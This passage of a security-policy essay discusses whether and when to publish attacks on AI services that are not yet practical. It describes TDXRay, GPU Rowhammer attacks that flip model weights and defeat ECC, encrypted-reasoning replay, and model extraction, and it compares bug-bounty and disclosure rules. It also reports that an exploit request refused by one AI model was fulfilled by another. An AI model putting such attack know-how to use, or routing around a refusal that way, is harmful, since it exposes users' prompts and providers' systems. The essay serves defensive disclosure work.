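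Excluding physical attacks still leaves attacks that an operator can run in software. In May 2026, another group presented TDXRay, an attack in which the host's software monitors which memory locations a TDX virtual machine uses. Splitting a prompt into tokens involves looking up pieces of text, so the pattern of locations depends on the words. The host could reliably recover a user's prompt from one recording of this pattern, with no extra equipment.

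The researchers also reported the work to AMD. AMD answered in its *TDXRay* (2026) that the work introduced no new vulnerabilities in AMD products, and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, "where appropriate". That makes tokenizer developers responsible for a protection that their users probably thought came with the hardware.

The same month, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. The method exploits flaws in the chip's security processor rather than deterministic memory encryption, so it doesn't turn TEE.fail into a remote attack. However, operators of those chips could use it to forge attestations without opening the case.

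Two side-channel attacks from 2025 require the attacker to run code on the same processor as the model. *Spill The Beans* uses the processor's cache to detect which entries the model has recently looked up in its token table. *GATEBLEED* measures delays that occur when Intel's built-in matrix accelerator powers down to save energy, and these can reveal which experts a mixture-of-experts model used. Both attacks are hard to use against large AI services, which usually run their models on graphics processors and don't let strangers run programs beside them.

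### Flipping bits in a shared graphics card

Some cloud services let several customers take turns running programs on the same graphics card. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one customer could ruin another's AI model this way.

The attack uses Rowhammer, an electrical weakness that researchers had previously exploited in the memory of ordinary processors. Memory chips store bits as small charges arranged in rows and renew them many times a second. If a program opens one row often enough between renewals, charge leaks from the neighboring rows and a bit there may flip. A defense in the memory tracks heavily used rows and renews their neighbors early. On Nvidia's RTX A6000, it could track only 16 rows per bank (a section of a memory chip), so Lin and colleagues used at least 17.

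The researchers found eight bit flips in four memory banks after testing each bank for about 30 hours. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-center card with a different type of memory.

One bit flip can be enough because of how computers store a model's parameters. In the common 16-bit format, part of each number is an exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655. The table shows the largest effect of one such flip among 50 attempts on each of five image-recognition models.

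| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.12% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.10% |

The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it changes. Lin and colleagues tested four of the eight on these models, and two changed less important bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

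The attacker needs no physical access, but the victim's model must occupy a weak bit in the same memory bank. In the experiment, the attacker found a weak bit in their own memory and freed the memory containing it. A popular memory manager then assigned that memory to the victim's program. The attack requires customers to share both the card and the memory manager. Nvidia's confidential computing prevents it by giving each customer whole cards.

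The attack also required the card's error-correcting code, or ECC, to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the card repair a single flipped bit. Many systems leave it off because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and, in the researchers' tests, slowed AI programs by 3 to 10%.

Lin and colleagues notified Nvidia on January 15, 2025, and then the major cloud companies. In July, Nvidia published a *Security Notice* (2025) advising customers to turn on ECC. The researchers agreed that this would stop their attack with reasonable overhead. At Nvidia's request, they held back their code until August 12, which gave operators about a month to change the setting after the attack became public.

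### When error correction stopped being enough

Nvidia's advice worked for about 13 months. The attack had looked manageable largely because it caused so few bit flips, but later teams found ways to cause more. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the results on the A6000.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
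| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer also gave the attacker administrator control of the whole computer by altering the tables that record which program may use which part of the card's memory, though ECC still stopped all three.

Earlier attacks spent much of their time opening decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in defense. GPUThor opens the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. The card merges repeated requests into one, which would prevent this, so Lin and colleagues found a way to spread the requests out and avoid the merging.

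There are so many flips that some fall close together. ECC on these cards probably protects memory in groups of 16 bytes. It repairs one flip in a group and detects two but can't repair them. Three or more can cause it to change the data incorrectly. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three across four types of card.

They then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again, causing an error that ECC couldn't correct about once an hour. Each one stops all work until somebody resets the card or restarts the machine, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. Detecting the error doesn't fully protect the data either, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds afterward. The researchers used that interval to gain administrator control with ECC on.

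They told Nvidia and three cloud companies on April 29, 2026, and Nvidia asked for an embargo until August 25. That day, OSG (2026), a group that supports shared scientific computing, alerted its members that Nvidia had published new guidance and that nobody had assigned a CVE.

GPUThor also makes it less reassuring that the attacker must share a card with the victim. An attacker still has to share the card to tamper with another customer's model, but an ordinary program can attempt to take over the computer even when only one customer is using the card.

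## Reasons for and against publishing an attack that is not yet practical

When nobody can yet carry out an attack, keeping it secret protects no one, and most users would have nothing to act on if it were published. The arguments for and against publishing therefore depend on predictions, mainly about how long the attack will remain impractical and what readers will do with the details.

### Warning the people who build and run systems

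A leak like the one in expert-choice routing is easiest to avoid before anyone has built a model around it. Researchers can't privately warn the designers of future systems, because they don't know who those designers will be.

The designer still has to read the paper and take it seriously. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which compares academic attacks with real ones, reports that people who work with machine learning have answered "Why do so?" when asked if they secure their systems. A paper about an attack that doesn't yet work on any system in use is unlikely to change their minds. Six months after *Quantamination* appeared, vLLM's documentation still offered the leaky setting without a warning, so researchers may need to contact the maintainers directly as well as publish a paper.

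Operators of existing systems also need to know which conditions protect them. An operator who turns off a graphics card's error correction to gain speed, or sends all customers' requests through one account, may be removing the only obstacle to an attack. If nobody has published the attack, the operator is unlikely to know that the change is risky.

Attackers can use the same information to decide which settings to look for. Defenders usually benefit more from it when they control the obstacle, because they can keep the setting as it is, while an attacker can only hope that somebody changes it. They benefit less when the obstacle is the price of computing or network noise, which they can't control.

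### Two precedents from cryptography

Cryptographers often say that attacks only get better. This is nearly true by definition, since attackers can always use the best published attack. But a researcher can't use it to predict how much an attack will improve or how soon, and two well-known attacks had very different histories.

The first attack was on SHA-1, a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint instead of the whole file. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. If somebody can make a harmless file and a harmful file that collide, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one. SHA-1's fingerprints are 160 bits long, so trying files at random should produce a collision after about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method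 that needed about 2^69, which made it roughly 2,000 times faster, but they had not produced a collision for the full function.

Twelve years later, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The calculation took about 2^63 steps. Better mathematics had cut the number of steps by a factor of around 60 since the first announcement, and faster hardware had made the remaining steps practical to run.

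The second was on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. Trying every 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 steps. In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the biclique attack, which tests keys in groups to reuse part of the work. It takes about 2^126.1 steps, so it is nearly four times faster than trying every key. It also requires the victim to decrypt 2^88 blocks of data that the attacker has chosen. A 2015 improvement reduced the number of steps to about 2^126.0.

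| | SHA-1 | AES with a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without the attack | 2^80 | 2^128 |
| Steps when first published | 2^69 (2005) | 2^126.1 (2011) |
| Steps after later work | 2^63 (2017) | 2^126.0 (2015) |
| Practical? | Yes, since 2017 | No |

The biclique attack started much further from being practical than the SHA-1 attack. If one step of each takes about the same amount of computation, the biclique attack needs 2^63, or about nine quintillion, times as much work as the SHA-1 collision did. Even if the price of computing halved every year, closing that gap would take 63 years. A researcher deciding whether an attack will improve should therefore ask how far it is from being practical, as well as whether anyone can think of a way to improve it.

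Publication seems to have been right in both cases. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a month before the collision appeared. Replacing SHA-1 across the internet took most of the time between the warning and the break, so waiting for a working collision would have been a mistake. The AES paper did little harm, because users could see that the attack was impractical and kept using the cipher.

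These precedents apply only loosely to AI services. SHA-1 and AES were public standards that thousands of organizations had to replace for themselves, while a provider can often fix its own service in days. Cryptographers can also measure how far an attack is from being practical by the number of steps it takes. There is no comparable way to measure the chance that a provider will enable a risky setting. Attacks on AI services have also progressed at very different speeds. Replaying encrypted reasoning became useful within about three months, while nobody appears to have extracted a commercial model's parameters beyond the last layer.

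### When somebody else would find it anyway

Secrecy achieves little if other people are about to make the same discovery, as happened with the last-layer attack.

The chance that someone else will find the same attack is a reason to tell the provider quickly, but only sometimes a reason to publish. Whether it is a reason to publish depends on who else is likely to find the attack, since criminals have less reason than academics to search for one that yields nothing yet.

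Publication might also make adversaries who had already found a flaw more comfortable using it, a possibility Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) raise in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. One reason might be that a widely known attack no longer points to a particular attacker.

### How much a paper helps an attacker

A good attack paper explains the mechanism, includes code, and suggests ways to improve the method. Somebody planning an attack would want the same information. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, developed a working attack using Green's post on encrypted reasoning as their starting point.

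Evidence about real attackers makes publishing such attacks less worrying. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. Attackers got past it with simple tricks known for decades. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients, calculations from a model's internal parameters that show which small changes to an input would most affect its output. Attackers who can succeed with simple tricks have little use for a paper describing a difficult method.

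The researchers acknowledge that such evidence has limits. They call proving that attackers never use gradients a *probatio diabolica*, an impossible proof, and their poster ends with "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" Proving that nobody is eavesdropping on encrypted traffic is even harder, because eavesdropping leaves no trace. Some attacks on AI services also have no easy substitute. A thief can steal a password by phishing, but there may be no easier way than such an attack to learn what a stranger asked a chatbot.

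Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers it easy to calculate a deceptive input but thinks it takes much more work to engineer a tool that produces many varied attacks. If he is right, publishing polished code helps an attacker more than publishing the idea.

### Wasted time and false alarms

Checking each report of a flaw takes time. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained that reports of flaws found with AI had overwhelmed the kernel's private security list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, several people would find the same flaw with automated tools and report it separately because they could not see each other's reports. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*,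 a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, described processes "bursting at the seams" as maintainers tried to handle so many reports privately.

Spending time on an impractical attack looks like a poor use of it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a way to reproduce the problem and does not treat an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. Many attacks on AI services would be reproducible in a laboratory but not on the live service.

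But this is mainly an objection to presenting such attacks as urgent. A security team doesn't have to respond to a paper, and it can quickly sort a private report whose first paragraph says what makes the attack impractical. ROI AI (2026), a company that had sent about a dozen reports to the cloud software project OpenStack, wrote in the same discussion that people were exaggerating how common duplicate reports were, and that duplicates helped maintainers decide what to fix first. The company was defending its own reports, so it had an interest in saying this.

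Exaggeration is harder for researchers to control. Headline writers who claim that scientists can read other people's chatbot conversations rarely mention that the attack required a modified model and control of nearly the whole batch. Readers may give up a safe service or start ignoring warnings. Some of the exaggeration starts with the researchers, as with the word "practical" in the introduction to *Quantamination*.

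A memorable name and a website increase publicity. In *Documentation*, a discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, Peisach (2026) complained that the people who disclosed a flaw called Dirty Frag had bought a domain name for it when no patch existed. Researchers can publish without a catchy name or website, and they can state in the abstract what makes the attack impractical, where journalists are most likely to see it. Yona and colleagues similarly called their attack on mixture-of-experts models "infeasible at present".

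### Threat models that no real attacker fits

Publishing unrealistic attacks may also lead other researchers to spend years defending against them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this criticism of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Dozens of papers had proposed defenses against image changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues called these problems "toy games" because the defense papers didn't connect them to any particular security concern.

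Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of somebody who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping or a thick border, so the attacker has no reason to make the changes invisible. A defense against invisible changes therefore doesn't help. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security benefit to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would face the restrictions those researchers assume.

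Apruzzese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after analyzing the relevant papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They want threat models to include costs, because real attackers abandon an attack that is too expensive and developers don't defend against one that is unlikely to occur. Counting queries isn't enough to measure those costs, since an attack that uses few queries may still take a person a long time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions.

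Later papers have both supported and qualified this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees that gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical, since a real attacker can't see the model's parameters and the detector doesn't answer outsiders' queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues the opposite about a malware detector, because an attacker without gradients could follow nearly the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best one. A white-box attack may therefore be unrealistic and still expose a real weakness.

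*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews documented cases in which people evaded machine-learning systems and concludes that attackers typically begin by finding a way to query the model as often as they like and see the result. This suggests that an attack blocked only by the number of queries it needs deserves more attention than one that requires a particular place in a batch, because attackers already look for ways around query limits.

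Diverting research to impractical attacks could slow the field considerably. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that poorly chosen objectives held back work on adversarial examples for a decade, as researchers kept proposing defenses that later tests broke. They argue that work on language models may repeat this pattern. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also report slow progress, even on problems they call "toy". But slow progress is also a reason to study simple problems, since a field that can't solve them is unlikely to solve harder ones.

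Publishing an unrealistic attack is easier to justify than building a research program on it. Gilmer and colleagues aimed their criticism at papers on defenses, and they accepted that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats while favoring those with a basis in real situations. A single paper on expert-choice routing fits that advice reasonably well, but fifty papers on defending it would not if no deployed model used it across customers.

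### How long a delay is worth

Once researchers have decided to publish, a simple model can help them decide when. Suppose the provider needs T days to fix the flaw. If the researchers wait that long, the public loses the benefit of knowing about it, worth b per day. If they publish at once, the chance that somebody exploits the flaw during those T days rises from p₀ to p₁, and exploitation would do harm H. Waiting is worthwhile when

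(p₁ − p₀) · H > b · T

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The table uses invented numbers, with b = 1 and T = 90.

| Kind of flaw | p₁ − p₀ | H | Harm prevented by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use it now | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | Wait |
| Impractical for lack of access | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | Publish |
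| Usable, but of little consequence | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 90 | Publish |

With H = 1,000, the two sides are equal when publication raises the chance of exploitation by 0.09. If the provider could finish the fix in nine days, an increase of 0.009 would justify waiting. A short delay can therefore make sense even for a fairly impractical attack if the fix is quick.

The result is most sensitive to p₁ − p₀, which is also the hardest number to estimate. Suppose researchers are 99% sure that their attack belongs in the second row, but there is a 1% chance that they have misjudged the obstacle and the attack belongs in the first. The expected increase is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.003. If H is 1,000, waiting would prevent harm of only about 3, which doesn't change the decision. If H is 100,000, waiting would prevent harm of about 300, so the researchers should wait despite being 99%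 sure that the attack belongs in the second row.

The model also holds only if a fix can arrive within the delay. If it can't, as with the memory encryption in processors that Intel and AMD have already sold, waiting only postpones the danger, unless customers can use the time to move their data elsewhere.

Researchers should notify the provider immediately, if there is anyone to notify, even if they plan to publish later or conclude that they can publish now. The formula compares publication dates, and a private message to a security team hardly changes the chance of exploitation. The message takes little time to write and read. It may also correct the researcher's estimate, because the provider knows its own configuration and can tell whether the obstacle really exists.

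Kohno and colleagues describe an exception, a scenario in which the manufacturer ignores security and would go to court to block the research. Telling the manufacturer first would harm users most, because they would stay vulnerable and never hear about the flaw.

### When outcomes and duties point in different directions

The delay model includes only harms and benefits, so it is consequentialist. Deontological ethics is instead based on people's rights and their duties to one another. Kohno and colleagues, two computer security researchers and a philosopher, created several scenarios to show how these approaches can lead to different decisions about disclosure.

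In the scenario closest to an impractical attack, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has gone out of business, and nobody can update the device. Nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and other engineers would learn nothing from it. The researchers must either disclose the flaw to everyone or keep it secret.

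A consequentialist would not publish, because publication can't prevent any attack but would frighten patients, and some would refuse the implant or have it removed and die sooner. Someone reasoning from duties would publish, because patients have a right to informed consent and the researchers may not decide for them. This duty applies even if most patients would prefer not to know.

The two approaches are closer together for real attacks that are not yet practical than they are in this scenario. The scenario assumes that other engineers would learn nothing from publication, but such lessons are the main benefit of publishing a leak in a routing method that nobody has deployed. If engineers can learn from it, a consequentialist may also favor publication. The scenario also assumes there is no chance that anyone will exploit the attack. If publication would lead to more attacks, someone who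 starts from duties must also consider the rights of the people attacked.

Customers who were promised a protection that confidential computing doesn't provide could reasonably say that they had a right to know its limits, even if no operator ever attached a device to the memory bus. The disagreement over publication remains in such cases because a calculation based only on expected harm leaves out this complaint.

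In the simplest case, where the manufacturer exists and will fix the flaw, Kohno and colleagues find that both approaches favor telling the manufacturer before the public. They don't recommend one approach over the other, and they warn researchers against using an ethical theory to justify a decision they have already made.

### When attackers have the same AI tools

Coordinated disclosure assumes that flaws are hard to find and that a finder's silence is therefore valuable. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that this is no longer true. Valsorda, who once led the Go programming language's security team, used to tell new members that they owed reporters a prompt response and public credit. In return, the project received a rare insight and enough confidentiality to ship a fix before the flaw became public.

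Valsorda thinks language models now find flaws as well as almost any human researcher. Both maintainers and attackers can run them, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for a disclosure. The hard part is telling which of the many possible flaws are real, and that is probably hard for attackers too. Confidentiality and embargoes therefore matter much less than they did.

Other maintainers report similar experiences. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, wrote in the oss-security discussion that independent groups were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, wrote there that embargoes now work against security because they leave users exposed to anyone who finds the same problem. Under the Linux kernel's new rules, which Tarreau drafted, people should publicly discuss most flaws found with AI, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges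 New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*.

Dahlman (2026) raised two good objections in the same discussion. The first was that the cost of discovery varies, and a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is different from one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. Tarreau replied that a determined attacker could run a small model many times. Dahlman also expected AI to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, so dropping the embargo would only interrupt the people writing the fix.

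Peisach objected that even if anyone could find a flaw, most people haven't looked for it, and publication tells them where to look. This seems right, and evidence used against embargoes supports it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had a description of each, but only 7% when it didn't. Madhavapeddy concludes that any leaked hint can defeat an embargo, but the result also means that an embargo gave a lot of protection as long as no hint leaked.

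AI tools raise both probabilities in the delay model. They raise p₀ because attackers can find more flaws without a published description, and p₁ because attackers can turn a published description into a working attack sooner. Waiting becomes less worthwhile if p₀ rises more, which is likely for an ordinary programming error in public code. It becomes more worthwhile if p₁ rises more, which may happen for an attack based on an unusual idea that few people would think of but many agents could implement.

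OpenAI still relies on embargoes for the most serious flaws. In October 2026, it proposed a plan based on its two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. As Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan, it has five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, prepare a fix and use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
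2. Selected organizations, such as hosting companies, get early notice so that they can prepare protections.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell more of the companies that distribute or run the software.
5. After the fix is public, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers decide which organizations hear about a flaw early, based on each one's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group reconsiders the schedule if the flaw leaks or somebody exploits it. The PHP case also shows the risk Valsorda describes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that a second company, Wiz, found both flaws independently.

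The two positions concern somewhat different situations. OpenAI's plan is for flaws that affect many products at once and that thousands of organizations have to fix. A provider that runs its own model can change its service without telling anyone else, so it needs much less time and the argument for a long embargo is weaker.

AI tools also weaken some obstacles more than others. They reduce the engineering work that Berlin identified as the main expense, and Green had a coding agent run most of the experiments on encrypted reasoning over a weekend. An attack that is impractical only because a specialist would need months to build it may become practical. But an agent can't choose which customers share a batch, and it can't attach a device to a memory bus. Researchers who rely on an obstacle when deciding to publish should check whether AI tools could weaken it.

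### Publishing part of an attack

Researchers can describe an attack but withhold part of it, temporarily or permanently. How well this works depends on what a reader would need to reconstruct the missing part.

| Withheld | Example | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| An exact result | The widths of two OpenAI models | The same attack, or another team's rough estimate |
| Working code, for a month | GPUHammer | Programming skill or a capable agent |
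| One step of the method | Measuring which experts a model used | Laboratory equipment and further research |
| Names of unprotected services | *Whisper Leak* | A few tests with the published code |

Withholding code used to impose a real delay because somebody had to write it again, but that delay is now shorter. Madhavapeddy, who maintains a library for web servers, received a private report of a flaw in it. Given a rough idea of the flaw, Madhavapeddy's AI agent built a working exploit in under a minute. One model had refused the request, but another complied. A missing step is harder to replace if it requires equipment or physical access rather than only programming.

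A vague description may also reveal more than its author intends. OpenAI warns in its plan that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and a public fix contains many details. About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy posted a fix for review, strangers' software was testing Madhavapeddy's website for the flaw. The same risk applies to open-source serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang, whose fixes are also public. A company that runs private software can fix it without showing anyone the change, so researchers can protect its service for longer by withholding details.

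Holding back code also makes it harder for other researchers to check the result. Apruzzese and colleagues call for researchers to release their source code so that others can find and correct mistakes that reviewers miss. For an attack that is not yet practical, such a mistake could be in the most important part, the estimate of how far the attack is from working. Delaying the code until a fix is ready, as Lin and colleagues did for GPUHammer at Nvidia's request, keeps most of the benefits of both releasing and withholding it. Permanent secrecy is easier to justify for a result that nobody needs to check the method, such as the width of a particular company's model.

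## What reporting policies ask of researchers and providers

A researcher who decides to report an attack that is not yet practical has to find someone who will accept the report. The major AI companies run programs for reporting flaws, but designed them mainly for attacks that somebody could use now. A report may concern a harm that a program covers, such as one customer reading another's text, and still not meet the program's standard of proof.

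### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft accept

OpenAI runs two bug bounties through Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programs. The older one covers security flaws. The second, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March, covers safety and abuse problems that may not count as security flaws. It accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, so recovering encrypted reasoning would probably qualify. It also accepts reports of flaws that expose other proprietary information, which might include a new way to extract a model's last layer.

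OpenAI's standard of proof varies with the type of report. A researcher who reports a way to hijack another person's AI agent must show that it works at least half the time. For other harmful actions by agents, the researcher must show "plausible and material harm". OpenAI may also reward a report outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. The attack on expert-choice routing has a remedy but does not currently lead to user harm.

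OpenAI now pays much more for usable attacks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and $100,000 for exceptional ones. Good reports earn a bonus. OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates the impact. A careful report on an impractical attack can isolate the bug and show when it could be exploited, but can't demonstrate the impact.

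In its July 2024 rules, OpenAI invited researchers to email papers to its disclosure team, which gave them another way to report work that doesn't suit a bounty. OpenAI also said it might, in very limited cases, reward academic research on topics such as the disclosure of model weights.

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its older reporting program and directed all reports to a public bug bounty. The bounty's May 7 rules require a working proof of concept and allow Anthropic to close "theoretical" reports produced by automated scanners or written by AI. A theoretical report by a person would presumably fail the proof-of-concept requirement. The rules mention neither model extraction nor side channels, so a researcher reporting either has to argue that the attack exploits a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure or code. The rules also exclude physical intrusion and compromises involving an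 insider, which would rule out attacks in which an operator attaches a device to a server's memory.

One provision that does suit impractical attacks lets Anthropic pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Anthropic told Green it might make this kind of change.

Google announced a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). According to SecurityWeek, the program covers theft of a model's parameters and pays up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from the more important products. Google's earlier criteria (Google, 2023) excluded imprecise model extraction, so Carlini and colleagues' exact copy of a last layer would have fit them better than an imitation of a whole model, although the imitation is more useful to a thief. The criteria also excluded misclassifications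 without "a compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm", which would exclude most impractical attacks of that kind.

When Microsoft introduced its severity scale for AI flaws, it explained that its existing categories already covered many attacks on AI systems (Microsoft, 2023). For example, stealing parameters from badly configured storage is ordinary information disclosure. The newer categories include attacks that infer hidden information by querying the model. Microsoft rates extracting a confidential model as critical and extracting other users' confidential inputs as important, one level lower. It counts such an attack only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy, and it also considers how easy the attack is to carry out.

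These ratings depend on how confidential the information is, so they can differ greatly from the harm an attack would do. The model-stealing category includes inferring a model's "architecture or weights", so the last-layer attack might be rated critical even though nobody has found a use for the layer. But Microsoft's example is a working copy of the whole model, and the ease of exploitation could raise or lower the rating. The scale doesn't mention side channels. An eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic never queries the model, so Microsoft would presumably assess that attack under its ordinary information-disclosure rules.

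### When the required proof would break the rules

Programs that ask for a demonstration also restrict how researchers can produce one. Anthropic forbids using tools that generate substantial traffic, attacking other people's accounts, and exploiting a flaw more than is needed to prove it. These limits are sensible because customers use the same service. But some attacks are impractical because they require a very large number of requests or a particular victim, so researchers can't demonstrate them on the live service without breaking the rules.

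Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem. Gu and colleagues tested shared caches using their own accounts as both attacker and victim, and Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything. Neither approach would help a researcher whose attack must fill almost every place in a batch, because the other places belong to real customers.

In that case, the researcher can demonstrate the attack on a private server and ask the provider whether its service uses the same configuration, which an engineer could often check by reading the code. A bounty program may close such a report for lack of proof, so the researcher should also send the report to the company's security contact and say that they aren't asking for payment.

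### Who decides when the finder may publish

OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorized publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI's newer safety program follows the same rules as its security program, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before publishing and sets no deadline, though it says it fully supports their right to publish.

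Both companies give themselves more freedom when they report flaws in other organizations' products.

| Situation | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw in OpenAI's products (2024 rules) | After OpenAI authorizes it, ideally within 90 days |
| Someone finds a flaw in Anthropic's products | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI finds a flaw in somebody else's product | Usually with the vendor's consent, but OpenAI may publish without it if the vendor is unlikely to act |
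| Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's product | After 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027 |

The third row comes from OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which also lets the company publish when contacting the vendor would be futile. OpenAI's rules for its own products don't give outside researchers an equivalent right.

Neither company has clear rules for what happens after it rejects a report, which is likely when the attack is impractical. Green treated the two companies' replies as permission to publish. A cautious researcher might wonder whether "no security implications" counts as the written confirmation that Anthropic requires. Stating a publication date in the first message would reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asked reporters to include any publication plans.

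A researcher's paper may be the only public record of a flaw in a hosted service. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers only to important, exploitable flaws, and generally not to flaws on its own servers. Customers can't update those servers, but without a public entry they may never learn that their data was exposed, and other providers may not learn which design caused the leak.

Safe harbor has limits too. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but it alone decides whether they did ("in our sole determination"). The promise doesn't mention account closures. OpenAI's 2024 rules extended safe harbor to research on model behavior that didn't qualify for a bounty, which matters because a researcher may not know in advance whether a finding will qualify. Longpre and Appel want providers to promise not to take legal action without evidence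 that a researcher broke the rules, so that the researcher wouldn't have to prove good faith.

### A definition that leaves out impractical attacks

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, for flaws it discovers during its evaluations. Transluce generally notifies the developer of a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. It allows more time only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

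Under Transluce's definition, a security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three other conditions. The attack on expert-choice routing is a useful test of that definition, although Transluce didn't discover it.

| Condition | Attack on expert-choice routing |
|---|---|
| The flaw is clearly defined and widely considered undesirable | Met, because one customer can read another's prompt |
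| Malicious actors could reasonably use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain a meaningful advantage | Not met, because the attacker needs almost complete control of the batch and no deployed text generator is known to be vulnerable |
| A specific technical fix exists and is feasible | Met for a new design, but doubtful for a model that a company has already trained |

The attack doesn't meet the second condition, so Transluce's usual practice of notifying developers first wouldn't apply. It also doesn't fit well in the policy's other category, behavioral flaws, which mostly covers what a model says and how well its safeguards work. The policy's examples include flattery, deception and extremist content. Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of these flaws.

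The factors it considers would still be useful here, including whether a developer is likely to fix the flaw during the delay and whether secrecy during that time would help or harm the public. For expert-choice routing, both are reasons for immediate publication, since there was no affected developer to wait for.

The third condition is harder to defend because it might exclude TEE.fail from the definition of a security vulnerability. A server's operator could carry out the attack, but Intel couldn't repair the memory encryption in processors it had already sold. A flaw that can't be fixed is just as much a security problem, though the lack of a fix is a good reason to reconsider the length of an embargo. Transluce partly addresses this with an exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when patching the system isn't feasible.

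Two other provisions in Transluce's policy suit attacks on inference. If a flaw could affect similar systems, Transluce may notify their developers and the platforms that host them. It may also skip advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt better policies.

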